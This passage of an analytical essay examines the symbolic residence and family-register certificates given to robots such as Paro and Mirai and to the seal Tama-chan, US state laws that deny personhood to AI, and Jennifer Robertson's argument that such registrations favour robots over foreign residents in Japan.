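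Mirai raises a more serious problem for the view that moral standing depends on how people respond. Dentsu made it a child partly because people forgive children's mistakes. If the view were right, a company could give a machine moral standing by designing an appealing character, and a less appealing machine with the same software would have less. The view also looks dangerous when applied to people, since slaves mattered no less for being treated as property. Relationships can still give people reasons to treat a machine with care, but they seem too easy to manufacture or withhold to settle on their own who counts as a person.

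### Documents with little legal force

Austin warns that an act "without effect" may still have consequences. A bigamist's second wedding, for example, is a crime even though it does not create a marriage. Mirai's certificate had no legal effect, but within weeks the World Economic Forum was using it to introduce a discussion of which rights AI should have.

Shibuya's partnership certificates for same-sex couples are more useful documents of this kind. Couples normally have to sign notarised agreements to get one. The ward's ordinance asks businesses to take the certificates into account, and the ward can publish the names of businesses that ignore its recommendations. Landlords, insurers and phone companies may then treat a certified couple as a family. By mid-2025, more than 500 municipalities had similar schemes.

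These certificates work because they help other people make decisions. For example, an insurer can already choose whom to accept as a beneficiary, and the certificate gives it evidence that the couple's relationship is serious. Mirai's registration doesn't serve this purpose because nobody has to make a comparable decision about Mirai.

Officials also react differently when a municipality alters a real record. In May 2024, the city of Ōmura in Nagasaki Prefecture gave a male couple an ordinary residence certificate that described one of them as "husband (unregistered)", wording that normally indicates a common-law marriage between a man and a woman. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications objected that this could cause practical problems, since other offices rely on such wording to decide who qualifies for benefits. The ministry does not seem to have objected to Mirai's certificate,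 presumably because no office would rely on it.

The shop stickers of Robot Friendly, a grassroots project that began in 2020, show how an unofficial document can help people who live with robots. Its founder, Tomomi Ota, has lived with the humanoid robot Pepper since 2014. Many owners of companion robots would like to take them to cafés and shops but stay at home because they are unsure whether the robots will be welcome. A business that welcomes robots can put up a blue sticker that reads "You can enter with your robot". According to *Asimov's Laws Have Been Rewritten in Japan (again)*, businesses certify themselves, and the project keeps a map of them. In Ota's idea of a robot-friendly society, people can also choose not to accept robots, provided they have thought about it.

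Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, interviewed one of the project's more than sixty volunteer ambassadors, an older man in Tokyo who lives with his wife and a small companion robot called SAKURA. He remembered shops that disapproved of people who brought robots. Four years earlier he had rarely seen anyone else out with one, but now he met other owners on trains and in parks. He valued the project mainly for the friends he had made among them. This is one enthusiast's recollection, and more people may have bought robots since then, but the sticker plausibly makes outings easier.

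The sticker gives SAKURA no right to enter. The shop already controls who and what comes through its door, and it uses the sticker to tell SAKURA's owner what it has decided. This is useful and requires no claim about what a robot is. The project's wider principles are more ambitious. One of the three "promises" it presented at the Osaka Expo in 2025 describes people and robots as members of society who act together. Gray concedes that today's robots cannot really take part in society in this way, and sees the project as preparing for ones that might.

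### Laws against AI personhood

In the United States, by contrast, recent state laws deny personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prevent them from marrying, owning property or running companies. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends on 31 December 2026.

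These laws count against the idea that legal personhood for a machine is a category error, because if it were, there would be no need to prohibit it. Legislators in Idaho and Utah evidently thought that a court or an agency might one day recognise an AI as a person, and wanted to prevent it. The Ohio bill also mixes a machine's legal status, which legislators can decide, with whether the machine feels anything, which they can't.

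Legislators do not always base personhood on mental abilities either. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which compares AI with embryos, notes that Idaho's definition of murder covers the killing of an embryo and that a bill there would make embryos full persons from conception. An embryo cannot hold a conversation as a chatbot can, so Idaho's lawmakers seem to care more about whether something is human than about its mental abilities.

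Utah law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in an AI. A symbolic certificate like Mirai's does neither, so it would probably be legal even there.

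## Do the registrations favour robots over foreign residents?

A souvenir certificate may do no legal harm and still offend people who cannot get the real document. Jennifer Robertson, the anthropologist who reported Paro's koseki, argues that robots in Japan have received marks of belonging that are still denied to foreigners who have lived there for decades. She links this to a long-standing policy of relying on machines instead of immigrants.

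No robot has gained a legal right that a foreign resident lacks. But the complaint that the registrations favour robots is partly justified as a criticism of their symbolism, particularly for the koseki, where foreigners still appear only as notes in a relative's entry.

### Robertson's argument

Robertson writes in *Human Rights vs. Robot Rights* (2014) that since the 1960s the Japanese state has chosen automation over immigration to keep the economy productive despite a shortage of workers. By 2014 the population was shrinking and ageing, and surveys suggested that Japanese people were more comfortable living and working with robots than with foreign carers or migrant workers. Some roboticists and politicians also wanted to give robots citizenship. Robertson found this troubling in a country with a poor record on the rights of minorities and non-citizens.

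Robertson's 2018 book, *Robo sapiens japanicus*, connects the robots to the family. In 2007 Shinzo Abe's government published Innovation 25, a plan for a society full of robots by 2025. It included a story about the Inobes, a three-generation family whose robots do the housework and help look after the children and grandparents. Robertson explains in her essay *Looking Ahead by Going Back* that the plan assumed women would be more willing to marry and have children if they had this help. She considers it a nostalgic vision of the traditional household, or *ie*, with robots added.

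The registrations matter to Robertson because they seem to make robots members of such households. Robertson concedes that Paro's koseki was "gimmicky" but still treats it as proof that a robot can become a citizen through a Japanese family. On this view, Paro's bond with its "father" was what counted, and being a machine did not disqualify it. Leonardo's *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus* quotes the book's claim of "growing popular support" both for denying civil rights to permanent residents and for giving citizenship and residency to robots, animals and cartoon characters.

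The book contrasts Paro with the zainichi Koreans, who came or were brought to Japan when Korea was its colony, and their descendants. The comparison is pointed because family registration determined which of them kept Japanese nationality. Colonial Korea had its own family registers. When the San Francisco peace treaty took effect in 1952, the Ministry of Justice took the view that everyone in a Korean or Taiwanese register had lost Japanese nationality. According to Jones, this included ethnic Japanese who had married into Korean families, while Koreans who had married into Japanese families remained Japanese.

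### Does Paro's koseki open "an avenue to citizenship"?

Robertson's claim that Paro's Japanese father gave robots a route to Japanese nationality fails under both the Nationality Act and the koseki rules. The Act grants nationality through descent from a Japanese parent or through naturalisation, and both are for human beings.

Until 2008, if a child had a foreign mother and an unmarried Japanese father who acknowledged paternity only after the birth, the child could become Japanese by notification only if the parents married. Children of Filipino mothers and Japanese fathers challenged this rule, and the Supreme Court struck it down. In its judgment, which Jones quotes, the Court called citizenship "an important legal status". Two years later, Nanto's mayor reportedly named a Japanese father on a document for the robot Paro. Anyone who had followed the children's case might not have found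 this funny, although the document gave Paro none of the legal status the children had sought.

### Tama-chan and the protest

The clearest objection from foreign residents concerned a real seal, Tama-chan. It first appeared in the Tama River in August 2002 and later moved to the Katabira River in Yokohama. The Japan Times' *Kawaii sea lion back in spotlight* (2003) reported that Yokohama's Nishi Ward had announced a residence certificate for the animal, and that foreigners were following the story closely.

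The ward registered the seal on 12 February 2003, after kindergarten children had applied on its behalf. According to The Japan Times' *Ward registers wayward seal as resident* (2003), the certificate gave its name as Tamao Nishi, its sex as male, its address as the bank of the Katabira River and its place of family registration as the Bering Sea. Real residence certificates list a place of family registration only for Japanese nationals, so the mock certificate presented Tama-chan as a citizen as well as a resident. The ward said that the certificate differed from authentic ones and that it did not count the seal in its population.

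Ten days later, about twenty foreign residents and supporters demonstrated in the ward, in seal costumes or with whiskers painted on their faces. The Japan Times reported in *Foreigners seek same rights as seal* (2003) that they wanted residence cards for long-term foreign residents, which would help them apply for driving licences and housing loans. Photograph captions in ImageLink's *Tama chan* also record the certificate and the rally. In *Equality Among Mammals in Japan*, Hall (2003) describes the appeal, in which the demonstrators asked how a foreign mammal without a visa had managed to become a resident.

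Foreign residents had a real grievance. In *Sealing the deal on public meetings*, Arudou (2003) pointed out that foreigners paid resident tax but could not register as residents, because the residence register was only for citizens. Arudou, an activist born in the United States, had already naturalised and so had his own koseki (family register).

Tama-chan the seal had no legal advantage over the protesters, since neither the seal nor the protesters were on the residence register. Foreigners were on a separate alien register, and national law prevented the ward from giving them the ordinary certificate. The ward could have printed special certificates for them too, but a bank wouldn't have accepted those or Tama-chan's. The protesters wanted a document they could use, and the seal was a good way to draw attention to their lack of one.

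### What changed in 2012

Foreign residents got residence certificates nine years later. *Alien registration system to change on Monday, July 9, 2012*, a notice from Kita City in northern Tokyo, told them that the alien register was ending and that they would now receive these certificates. The change particularly helped families with one foreign parent. Previously, that parent was normally missing from the household's certificate, so the Japanese parent could appear to be raising the children alone.

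The reform was part of a wider overhaul of immigration control, and there is no sign that the rally caused it. The old alien register had included people without a valid visa, but the new system excludes them.

When Paro received its document in 2010, foreigners were still outside the residence register. By 2017, when Shibuya gave Mirai a souvenir residence certificate, foreigners living in the ward could get a real one. *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Shibe and Tebble's review of Robertson's book, says that foreigners and zainichi Koreans are refused the family registers (koseki) and special residency permits that robots receive. When the book appeared, this complaint was fair for the koseki but no longer for residence certificates.

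The koseki itself did not change. In Anchorage, Robertson gave the example of a young Korean man who marries into a Japanese family and appears only as an addendum to its register. He can get his own koseki by naturalising, but he normally has to give up his Korean nationality.

Citizenship still makes a practical difference. Foreign residents cannot vote in national or local elections. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that even permanent residents have no legal right to public assistance, although municipalities can choose to provide it. The Japanese text of the constitution also gives many rights to "nationals", and the courts have had to decide how far foreigners share them. These are serious disadvantages, but Paro's registration does not give it the right to vote or claim public assistance either.

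### Robots instead of immigrants

Robertson thinks that Japan uses robots to avoid immigration, and *Robots Instead of Immigrants*, a 2019 article, similarly argues that robots seem to be replacing immigrants by filling labour shortages in particular fields. McCoy reports from Robertson's talk that more than 80% of those asked in a survey would like a robot carer of their own. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can want a robot and still welcome a foreign nurse.

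The population figures are also evidence against the idea that Japan favours robots over foreign residents. Japan had about 2 million foreign residents in 2012 and 3.96 million in June 2025, roughly 3.2% of the population. In 2019 the government introduced a visa for "specified skilled workers", including carers. More than 44,000 carers held this visa at the end of 2024, and other foreign carers come as trainees or on other visas. The government has set a ceiling of 135,000 for care work under this visa over the five years from April 2024. Even if Japan once had a policy of using robots instead of foreign carers, its policy now is to use both.

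Today's care robots could hardly replace these workers. Robertson stresses that most robots are prototypes and that publicity films often speed up their movements. *Feeling Futures of Diversity in Japan* (2023), an article by the anthropologist Daniel White in Anthropology News, cites James Wright's study of the humanoid robot Pepper in a Japanese care home. Staff had to operate Pepper, and Wright concluded that care robots displace skills and human contact more than they replace workers. Foreign carers might then keep their jobs but have less use for their training, which would hurt them more than giving certificates to robots does.

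Robertson could reply that letting people in to work is different from accepting them as members of society. The basic form of the new visa normally lasts no more than five years and does not allow workers to bring their families. Carers who pass a national examination can move to a longer-term status, but many will have to leave. These restrictions support her concern about belonging more than her claim about automation.

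### Culture and Shinto

Popular accounts often attribute Japan's apparent fondness for robots to religion. Freethink's *In Japan, humanoid robots could soon become part of the family*, for example, points to Shinto's animist belief that objects can have a spirit and personality, and quotes Robertson in support. Robertson herself is more cautious. She told White in an interview that roboticists' religious backgrounds do not seem to affect how they work together in the laboratory. She also says she took care in her book to avoid the stereotype that Japanese people prefer robots to human company.

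Some reviewers think she did not always succeed. Shibe and Tebble object to broad statements about how "the Japanese" see the world. Another review, Borthwick's *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2020), criticises the book's generalisations about Shinto and Buddhism and finds its picture of politics too top-down, with Abe standing for the whole state. The criticism about politics matters here because Paro's document reportedly came from a mayor, and Mirai's from a ward working with an advertising agency. There is no evidence that either the mayor or the ward was carrying out a national immigration policy.

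Gray's interviewees mentioned Shinto, Buddhism and friendly cartoon robots when they explained why they were open to artificial beings. Gray treats these as language that particular groups use to understand and justify their work, not as proof of a single Japanese worldview. Gray also cites Selma Šabanović, who found that robotics researchers construct stories of Japanese uniqueness. A roboticist who credits Shinto may be sincere, but may also be repeating a story that helps promote the work.

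Shinto is a poor explanation of the registrations, because Saudi Arabia and Albania gave machines a higher status without it. The characters' popularity also gave Japanese towns an ordinary reason to issue the certificates.

Ancient tradition is also not a good explanation of why the koseki leaves foreigners out. Jones warns against attributing Japanese family law to vague notions of culture, since it dates only from the 1890s and drew heavily on European models. Before the post-war reforms, a foreigner who married into a Japanese family could enter its koseki and become Japanese. This complicates Robertson's account, because she connects both the acceptance of robots and the exclusion of foreigners to the ideal of the traditional household, which could admit a foreign spouse. Today's koseki can do so only if the spouse naturalises.

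### Belonging as a symbol

Robertson's argument is stronger as a claim about whom a town finds easy to welcome. Nishi Ward said it had acted because many residents felt that Tama-chan was "more or less like a fellow ward resident". At the time, some foreigners who had lived and paid tax in the ward for decades could not register as residents. The ward probably meant them no insult, and its residents may have liked their foreign neighbours as much as they liked the seal. But officials had found a playful way around the rules for an animal, and the foreigners could reasonably ask when someone would change the rules for them.

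The same complaint is weak against Mirai, because foreigners in Shibuya already had the real certificate. It is strongest against Paro, because imitating a koseki for a robot makes light of a document that Japan once used to strip many Koreans of their nationality, and that their descendants still cannot have without naturalising. Nanto could have avoided imitating a koseki by choosing a different souvenir, such as a special residence certificate, but in 2010 foreigners could not get real residence certificates either.

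Companies have since begun to talk about including robots. GROOVE X, which makes the companion robot LOVOT, has used diversity as a theme in advertising it. As White reports in Anthropology News, the company's founder, Kaname Hayashi, said in 2020 that diversity had so far referred to skin colour and gender, but that the border between living and nonliving things might disappear. White worries that this kind of diversity could disadvantage other humans. It doesn't have to, since someone can be kind to both a robot and a foreign neighbour. But a robot is much easier to include than a foreign resident, who may want a vote, a pension or visas for family members.
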